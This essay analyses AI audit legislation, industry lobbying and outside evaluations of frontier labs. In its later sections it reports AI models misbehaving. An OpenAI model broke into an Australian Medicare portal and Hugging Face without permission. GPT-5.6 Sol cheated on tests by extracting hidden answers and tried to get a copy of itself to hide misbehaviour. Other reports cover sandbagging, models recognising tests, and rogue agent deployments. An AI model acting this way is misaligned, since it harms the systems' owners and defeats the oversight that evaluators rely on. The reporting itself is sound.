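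California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was the first big test of how AI companies would respond to proposed audits. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, and give the attorney general the full version on request.

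OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government, rather than a state, should regulate the most serious risks. Anthropic asked for changes and, after winning some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main national business lobby, also opposed the bill. Its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work. The letter also warned that the bill could deter small companies from using open-source models, but it did not object to the audit requirement.

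Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, excerpted by CalMatters, he objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

AI developers' opposition to SB 1047 is weak evidence that they object to audits, because the bill gave them other reasons to oppose it. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down, and would have let the attorney general sue them.

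Over the next two years, California legislators repeatedly added audit provisions to AI bills and then removed them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed most of these attempts in its July 2026 analysis of SB 813.

| Bill | Companies the audit would have covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Became law without the audit |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Became law without the audit |
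| AB 1064 | Developers of companion chatbots for children | An earlier version included the audit; Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 503 | Developers of AI used in health care | Lost the audit; still awaiting an Assembly vote in July 2026 |
| AB 1018 | Developers of software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care | Lost the audit by late August 2026 |

SB 53 is the most telling case because it covered the same kind of company as SB 1047. Its auditors would have checked every year whether a developer was following its own safety policy and reported to the attorney general. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), tech industry lobbying weakened the bill. Industry pressure could plausibly explain why the audit was removed, but legislators also drop audits to save money or to win a governor's signature. The committee doesn't say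 who asked for any of these removals.

### How SB 813 changed

In March 2025, Sen. McNerney replaced the text of his bill SB 813, originally about occupational therapists' patient records, with a plan for state-approved private certifiers and legal protection for the developers they certified.

Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the new version because of the shield. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because they feared it would shut industry out of the certifying bodies. A Senate committee shelved the bill in May 2025. McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the shield, and with a new state commission in place of the attorney general.

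By August 2026, the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars and noted that the agency due to house it had opened only on July 1. The state's Department of Technology had "serious concerns" that the commission's work would overlap with its own duties under SB 53. Industry groups also disliked the commission.

On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and its standards. The same amendments added a statement that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California.

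CalMatters lists the changes only as "author's amendments", and the published analyses don't identify who asked for them. Industry had a motive, but so did a state department and any legislator worried about the budget. The software trade association BSA welcomed the changes the next day but still opposed the bill, so McNerney did not win it over, if that was his aim.

McNerney's statement about voluntary audits spelled out something that was already true. The Appropriations Committee had described the scheme as voluntary three weeks earlier.

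Less conspicuous amendments on August 26 affected auditors' independence more. The August 24 version barred an IVO from having any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on a company it assessed. The signed law omits "financial" and lets an IVO accept payment from that company at market rates.

The definition of an audit changed at the same time. On August 24, an audit meant assessing whether an AI system met the safety, reliability and security requirements in state law. Two days later, it meant assessing the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. For the hiring tool, this roughly means that an auditor would no longer check whether it treats applicants lawfully, but whether the vendor has a process to ensure that it does.

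Again, the record doesn't show who wanted these changes. The one about payment could have an innocent explanation. A strict ban on financial dependence might have ruled out every auditor paid by its client, and a voluntary scheme with no public funding would then have had no auditors. But both changes also made the law easier on the companies being audited.

The bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 37 to 0. Anthropic supported it and wrote to legislators that independent evaluators would "check the homework" of AI developers, but that more work remained to ensure developers faced such checks.

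### OpenAI's endorsements

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). On the day the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

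This support is the best evidence that frontier developers don't oppose every compulsory audit, but it committed them to fairly little. The audits don't begin until January 2028, and they will partly assess whether each developer has followed a framework it wrote itself. A company that already has a framework also gives up little by backing a law that makes its rivals write one.

In California, OpenAI supported a bill that its own trade group opposed. BSA's letter against SB 813 lists OpenAI as a member. Two weeks later, on September 9, OpenAI said in a blog post that it supported both SB 813 and AB 1405, Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. Newsom signed both bills that day. OpenAI is not among the supporters that Senate staff listed on August 30, when the legislature voted on SB 813.

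OpenAI publicly supported the bill too late to affect the vote, and it was paying dues to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. Its membership doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere, because a trade association can't agree with every member about everything.

Later that month, OpenAI went further when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

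OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill, which at that point would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The override could have appealed to a company that dislikes state regulation, but the federal plan wasn't an obvious way to avoid audits. The June draft behind the bill called for an audit every six months by federally licensed auditors, while Illinois requires one a year and doesn't license auditors.

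### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's stated position has become stricter. In 2024, the company expected the law to eventually require some kind of third-party testing, but thought it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of the largest models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

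In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim compared it with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker.

Both bills would make developers hire outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify their own qualifications. They would need no license, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

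The draft would also make it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that nothing in the draft required the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

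Like the FRONTIER Act at the time, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

The October draft differs most sharply from Anthropic's own June proposals, which included published standards for evaluators, a possible licensing system, and public or pooled funding so that an evaluator would not depend on any one developer. The draft contained neither standards nor licensing, both of which would limit a developer's ability to choose a lenient evaluator.

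Hashim argues that Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after the Trump administration targeted it. That would explain why the bill involves a court, since a company that fears hostile officials would rather argue before a judge. It explains self-certification less well, because Anthropic could have proposed a licensing body outside the administration's control, like the nonprofit overseer that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

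Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Hashim also credits the draft with better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

Amodei's November essay called for much more outside testing and government power than the draft leaked in October. If Anthropic revises the draft to match the essay, the October version will look like a mistake. Until then, the draft is probably better evidence than the essay of what the company has been asking Congress to pass.

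### Meta in Europe, and money in elections

In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

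Meta's Joel Kaplan complained that the European code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the AI Act required. He was objecting to the code in general, so his complaint should not be counted as a refusal of audits specifically. Fourteen months later, Meta promised the White House that it would hire an external auditor. Nobody could fine Meta for breaking that promise, whereas European regulators can enforce the law behind the code with fines.

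Campaign spending is weaker evidence. Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

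The RAISE Act doesn't require audits, so the campaign against Bores is mainly evidence of hostility to state regulation. The campaign may still discourage legislators elsewhere from proposing audits, since an audit requirement would be stricter than the law that made Bores a target.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

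*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four voluntary steps, including setting up "robust internal controls" and working with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate reports from the internal and external auditors. The signers said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing".

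The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
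| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor, which called the accord nonbinding but wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to it. That seems fair, since the administration has other ways to pressure these companies.

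The bigger problem is that the companies and the White House have left much undecided, including what the auditor would do. In September, the auditor's job was to assess whether a company's internal controls worked. By December, it was to "monitor model safety", in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could do the first job with interviews and documents, but the second would require continuing access to the models.

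The order of the deadlines is also odd. Each company will hire its auditor a month before the standards the auditor is supposed to check are due, and its board committee is due to review compliance by the same day as the standards. Unless a company moves faster than it promised, the committee will probably meet before the auditor has had much to examine.

Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The announced commitments also don't spell out:

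- what would make an auditor qualified or independent
- how much of the company the auditor may see
- whether anyone outside the company will read the report
- what happens if the auditor finds that the controls don't work

The White House would count a company as having met the December deadline whether it signed a contract with a consulting firm for a few weeks of interviews or gave a specialist team full access to its models for a year.

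Companies could make the promise firmer by writing it into their published safety frameworks, which California can enforce.

### Resistance, support, or support on easy terms

The claim that vendors resist audits fits the trade associations best. BSA opposed even a voluntary scheme. The California Chamber wanted AB 1018's audits deleted rather than improved. Most of their members sell or use ordinary business software, like the hiring tool, and would gain little from a rule written for frontier models. Companies of that kind have so far mostly resisted compulsory audits.

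OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a compulsory audit in Illinois, perhaps because they sincerely want outside checks. Requests for a single national law, a slow start and a right to go to court don't by themselves prove bad faith, since a sincere supporter could also want them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked for the government to have the power to block models, which could be used against Anthropic's own products.

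But the rules these companies have backed mostly leave them in charge of the audit. Under the Illinois rules, SB 813 and the White House accord, the company can choose and pay its auditor. Anthropic's draft would have gone further and let the auditor vouch for itself. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backed, is a partial exception because it would license auditors. A lenient auditor can be worth far more to a developer than the audit fee, so a company could sincerely support audits and still fight hard to keep choosing its own auditor.

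On balance, frontier developers seem to support audits on terms they can shape. This judgment is based mainly on two companies and less than a year of lobbying, so it could easily change.

Under California's ASSURE Act (AB 1), the state would choose the evaluators, so companies' responses to the bill should be a good test of their views on audits. A company that opposes audits altogether will try to defeat the bill. A sincere supporter might ask for better security rules or a narrower scope, but would accept evaluators it didn't choose. A company that wants audits on its own terms will endorse the use of evaluators but ask to choose them itself.

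The contracts the six companies are due to sign by December 31 will be just as informative, if anyone publishes them. The clauses to look for cover access, the auditor's right to publish, and who can fire the auditor. Marked-up drafts of SB 813 from the last week of August might also show who wanted the word "financial" removed.

A developer's response when an auditor first reports a serious problem will be the best evidence of why it agreed to be audited. If it wanted the check and not just the certificate, it will fix the problem and hire the same auditor again rather than look for another.

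## How companies' own safety claims compare with outside assessment

Outsiders can check an AI company's safety claims against what the company publishes, or they can examine its systems directly. Researchers have mostly compared documents because they can do so without permission. Examining a system usually requires the vendor's cooperation, and a few frontier developers cooperated more with outsiders in 2026 than they had before.

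### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included having outsiders test their models, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do, but the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

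In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

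The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

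A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got no point for it, so these scores don't mean that companies broke almost half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may also have a good reason to say little about how it guards its model weights, since the details could help a thief.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own documents, with no leaks, news reports or outside analysis, so a company that exaggerated would have scored well. Companies that make no audio or image models could get the points for watermarking such content without doing anything. Meta got its child-protection point for working with a child-safety group, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

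The commitments were also vague, which is partly why the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. An auditor would also struggle to judge a promise to "empower" a safety team. The 2026 White House accord has the same flaw, because it leaves the external auditor's job mostly undefined.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies a stricter standard. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and grouped it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The experts applied their own view of good practice, regardless of what the companies had promised.

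None of the nine companies scored above a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Four of the nine also appear in the White House study.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |

The gap probably exists because the White House commitments were easy to keep, and a company can do most of what it promised while still doing much less than independent experts want. The two studies measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that these companies became less careful after 2024.

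The index also scores companies on whether they answered the institute's own survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The panel includes the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A developer that opposes such regulation could therefore lose marks for its politics as well as its safety practices. The experts could weight the indicators however they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret.

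The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It didn't try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because the companies disclose so little about it. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey.

Its most useful finding, which does not depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Anthropic, for example, now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

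If a company weakens its safety policy before doing something the old version prohibited, an auditor hired to check whether it follows the policy would find no violation. A legislature could partly fix that by making auditors report every commitment the company has weakened since the last audit, so that the public learns about the change from someone other than the company.

### What companies disclosed about their own failures

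In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering information about their own systems. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, but not to make them public.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When some OpenAI staff used the model, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

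Anthropic published its second risk report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result.

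For eleven months, Anthropic's safeguards were weaker than the company believed, so anything it said about them in that time could have been sincere but wrong. That is a good reason to want outside checks even on honest companies.

On June 18, an OpenAI model got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, an Australian government agency. The model had found a way to make the server run instructions without a password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing old training runs after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On September 10, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to one of the agency's public inboxes.

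The government therefore learned of the breach after 84 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response. It had wanted to finish its investigation first, but now accepts that it should have shared its early findings.

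OpenAI itself didn't know about the breach for about two of those three months, so a law requiring prompt notification would have shortened only the last four weeks or so. Finding the breach sooner would have required someone to read the records of what the model was doing in training. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on public models, so an outsider couldn't have found the problem by testing OpenAI's products. The agency was also slow and didn't ask OpenAI for details until September 22.

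OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the next day because it treated it as an ordinary security incident, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. But it attributed a separate incident, in which its agents were active on a wiki, to "misalignment", meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions. The Israeli news site CTech reported that OpenAI discussed the wiki incident publicly only after outsiders had reported it.

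OpenAI said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Until it has one, how quickly a company discloses an incident will depend on how its staff classify it, and they have a reason to choose the category that draws less attention. A legislature could remove that choice by basing the duty to report on what happened to the victim. Services Australia needed to know that someone had got into its server, whether or not OpenAI considered it a security matter.

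Disclosure also makes honest companies look bad. METR searched public documents for cases in which AI agents misbehaved, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 24 that had enough detail to include. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. None came from Google or Meta. These counts depend on how much each company publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's or that Google's never do. But a customer or journalist who simply counts incidents will reach that conclusion, which gives every company a reason to publish less. Compulsory reporting would make the counts easier to compare and remove the advantage of staying silent.

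### When outsiders examined the same system

METR has examined frontier developers' systems more often than most outsiders, and its access has varied a great deal.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. METR could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire.

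METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The result therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
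|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion partly on other test scores that OpenAI had provided.

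The test was still worth doing because, in a self-declaration, the company could have reported only the 11-hour figure. Few readers would then have known that a different way of counting produced a figure more than 20 times as high.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve the summary. METR says OpenAI used this right only to check for confidential material and that METR's conclusions did not change. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. The same approval terms had applied to METR's test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025.

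With Anthropic, METR has mostly reviewed the company's written arguments that its models are safe enough, looking for flaws in them. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and had access to an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would improve the report in places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the second version it had reviewed.

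In May, METR (2026) published a second review, this time of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research, again in an original and an updated version. METR again expected the public report to change. This process gives readers a better report and an outsider's criticisms of it. But the outsider starts from the company's list of risks and choice of evidence, so it may also miss dangers the company hasn't thought of.

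METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the deepest of these exercises, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

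No company could veto METR's report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement. But each company could redact its own information, and could drop out without the public knowing. METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a customer choosing between two developers would want.

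METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR's *Updates* lists under October 2026.

In these cases, outsiders found weak spots that a company's own staff had missed, or showed that a number was less certain than it looked. They rarely showed that the company had lied. This should reassure vendors a little, since a bad finding is more likely to concern a mistake than a fraud. It also means that honest companies can learn from an audit.

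### Who decides whether there is an outside check

The developer usually decides whether an outside group can evaluate its model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer, which was either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and METR did not need permission because those companies publish their models' weights. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

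The list doesn't cover other groups that may have tested Google's or Meta's models. But it shows that outside testers need an invitation from the developer to see an unreleased model, and a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to invite them.

The Frontier Model Forum defends this arrangement, writing that developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. That is sometimes true, because testing a half-finished model or a broken safeguard would waste time. But it also means the developer chooses when and how deeply its own claims are checked. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

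### What queries alone can't reveal

Someone who can only send queries to a model can show that a safeguard fails by getting the model to give dangerous instructions once. But they can't tell from queries how the developer's staff use the model, or whether the staff read the warnings from their monitoring software.

In its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR discusses incidents OpenAI had shared in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, since a company that finds small problems will probably notice larger ones. But it warned that future models might get better at evading the monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

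Documents only partly solve the problem because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, they describe how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works under stress. Repeating a company's own test is also difficult. An outside assessor needs an almost identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and even then the model can give different answers to the same question.

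Vendors have some reason to fear leaks. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an auditor that holds the secrets of four competing developers is an attractive target, so auditors will need better security if they are given deeper access.

### Tests that a model can recognize

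All testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, and that assumption is becoming less reliable. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions only then. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another group with early access to the model, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned far less often than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was in a test. The new model may be worse at recognizing tests, or it may recognize them just as well and no longer write this down.

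The news site Forkast favors the second explanation. It also describes a test for "sandbagging", deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. The model tried to work out what Apollo was measuring and adapt to it, but in about 70% of these samples its guess was completely wrong. For now, this model seems to be bad at cheating, but a more capable one might guess correctly.

Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. METR writes that if future models misbehaved much less in its tests, it might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. An auditor can't easily put that in a report, since a hospital deciding whether to buy the product would get little use from being told that the auditor found no problems and that this may be a bad sign.

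Outsiders can reduce the problem of models recognizing tests by studying how a model behaves in real work. The developer has those records, so outsiders again need access. The hiring tool has not posed this problem so far, because a simple scoring program can't tell an auditor's applications from real ones unless its vendor programs it to, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests.

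### Short visits to a moving target

Outside assessments rarely last long. The METR pilot assessed the four companies over four weeks, and the examination of OpenAI's monitoring took three. With so little time, assessors have to choose what to examine. A three-week assessment would have missed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers if the gap had fallen outside the chosen sample.

Tests before release also come too late for some risks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use". By then, the model might already have caused harm inside the company, as happened in Australia.

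Outside reviews can come out months after the company report they assess. Anthropic's risk report covering February to July came out on August 14. METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20 and its review of the automated research section on November 5, almost twelve weeks after the report. In the meantime, it had also published a test of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, so anyone who waited for the reviews was reading about an earlier stage of the company's work. A careful review of a long technical document takes time, so the delay doesn't reflect badly on METR.

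Yearly audits, like those Illinois will require, face the same difficulty. In 2025, METR published five reports covering new OpenAI models, in January, February, April, August and November. An auditor who finished in June could not have assessed the models in the last two reports, which included GPT-5.

The measurements are also getting less precise. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes, and was fairly sure it lay between 75 and 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, the top was eight times the bottom under METR's standard method, and almost 900 times the bottom when METR excluded attempts at cheating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best tests of whether a model can automate research no longer distinguish between strong models.

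It makes sense to audit companies more often and tie less of the work to particular releases. METR designed its pilot that way and ran a second exercise from August to October 2026.

### What an outsider can verify now

With enough access, it is usually easy to check a safety claim about something that has already happened, but usually no one can check a claim about something that hasn't.

| Claim by a vendor | Can an outsider verify it now? | What the outsider needs |
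|---|---|---|
| "We ran every test our policy requires" | Yes | Dated records and interviews with staff |
| "Last year our tool advanced women 75% as often as men" | Yes | Complete data on real applicants |
| "The model scored below our danger limit" | Mostly | The same model, prompts and scoring rules |
| "Our monitoring catches agents that misbehave" | Only if it is false | Weeks inside the company |
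| "The model can't carry out a serious cyberattack" | Only if it is false | Strong testers, and tests the model doesn't recognize |
| "The model is safe" | No | An agreed definition of "safe", and knowledge of every future use |

Outside auditors can disprove many safety claims that they can't prove. For example, if an auditor gets an agent past a company's monitoring, the company's claim that the monitoring catches such agents is wrong. If the auditor fails, the monitoring may be good, or a more skilled attacker may succeed later.

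Neither developers nor auditors can prove that a model is safe. Developers have better access and more time than any auditor, yet OpenAI's own tests missed failures that its staff later ran into. Both can offer only a judgment, but an auditor's has the advantage of coming from someone who doesn't profit from the release.

Auditors can do the compliance checks that Illinois will require, but they cannot honestly certify that a model is safe, so a law cannot reasonably make a model's release depend on that certification. It could instead require that named tests find no serious problem, and leave an official to decide whether that is good enough.

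Even an accurate audit could miss a danger. If an auditor had visited OpenAI just before its staff began to use the long-running model, the auditor could have correctly confirmed that OpenAI had run all its usual tests. The failures appeared only once people gave the model real work.

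## Whether auditors paid by the audited company report the truth

An auditor can also find a danger and leave it out of the report. Under most of the new AI audit rules, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and a lenient auditor can be worth far more to a frontier developer than the audit fee. AI audits are too new for anyone to have measured how often auditors give in to that pressure, but researchers have measured it in older industries, most directly in a study of industrial pollution in India.

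### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, sample the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

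Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. So many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery moved 233 plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

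- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same spots and without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

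Near the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning those plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
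| Particulate readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Particulates are the dust and soot in chimney gases. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of particulate readings exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have invented readings low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

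The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, not from better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The clearest reductions were in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants.

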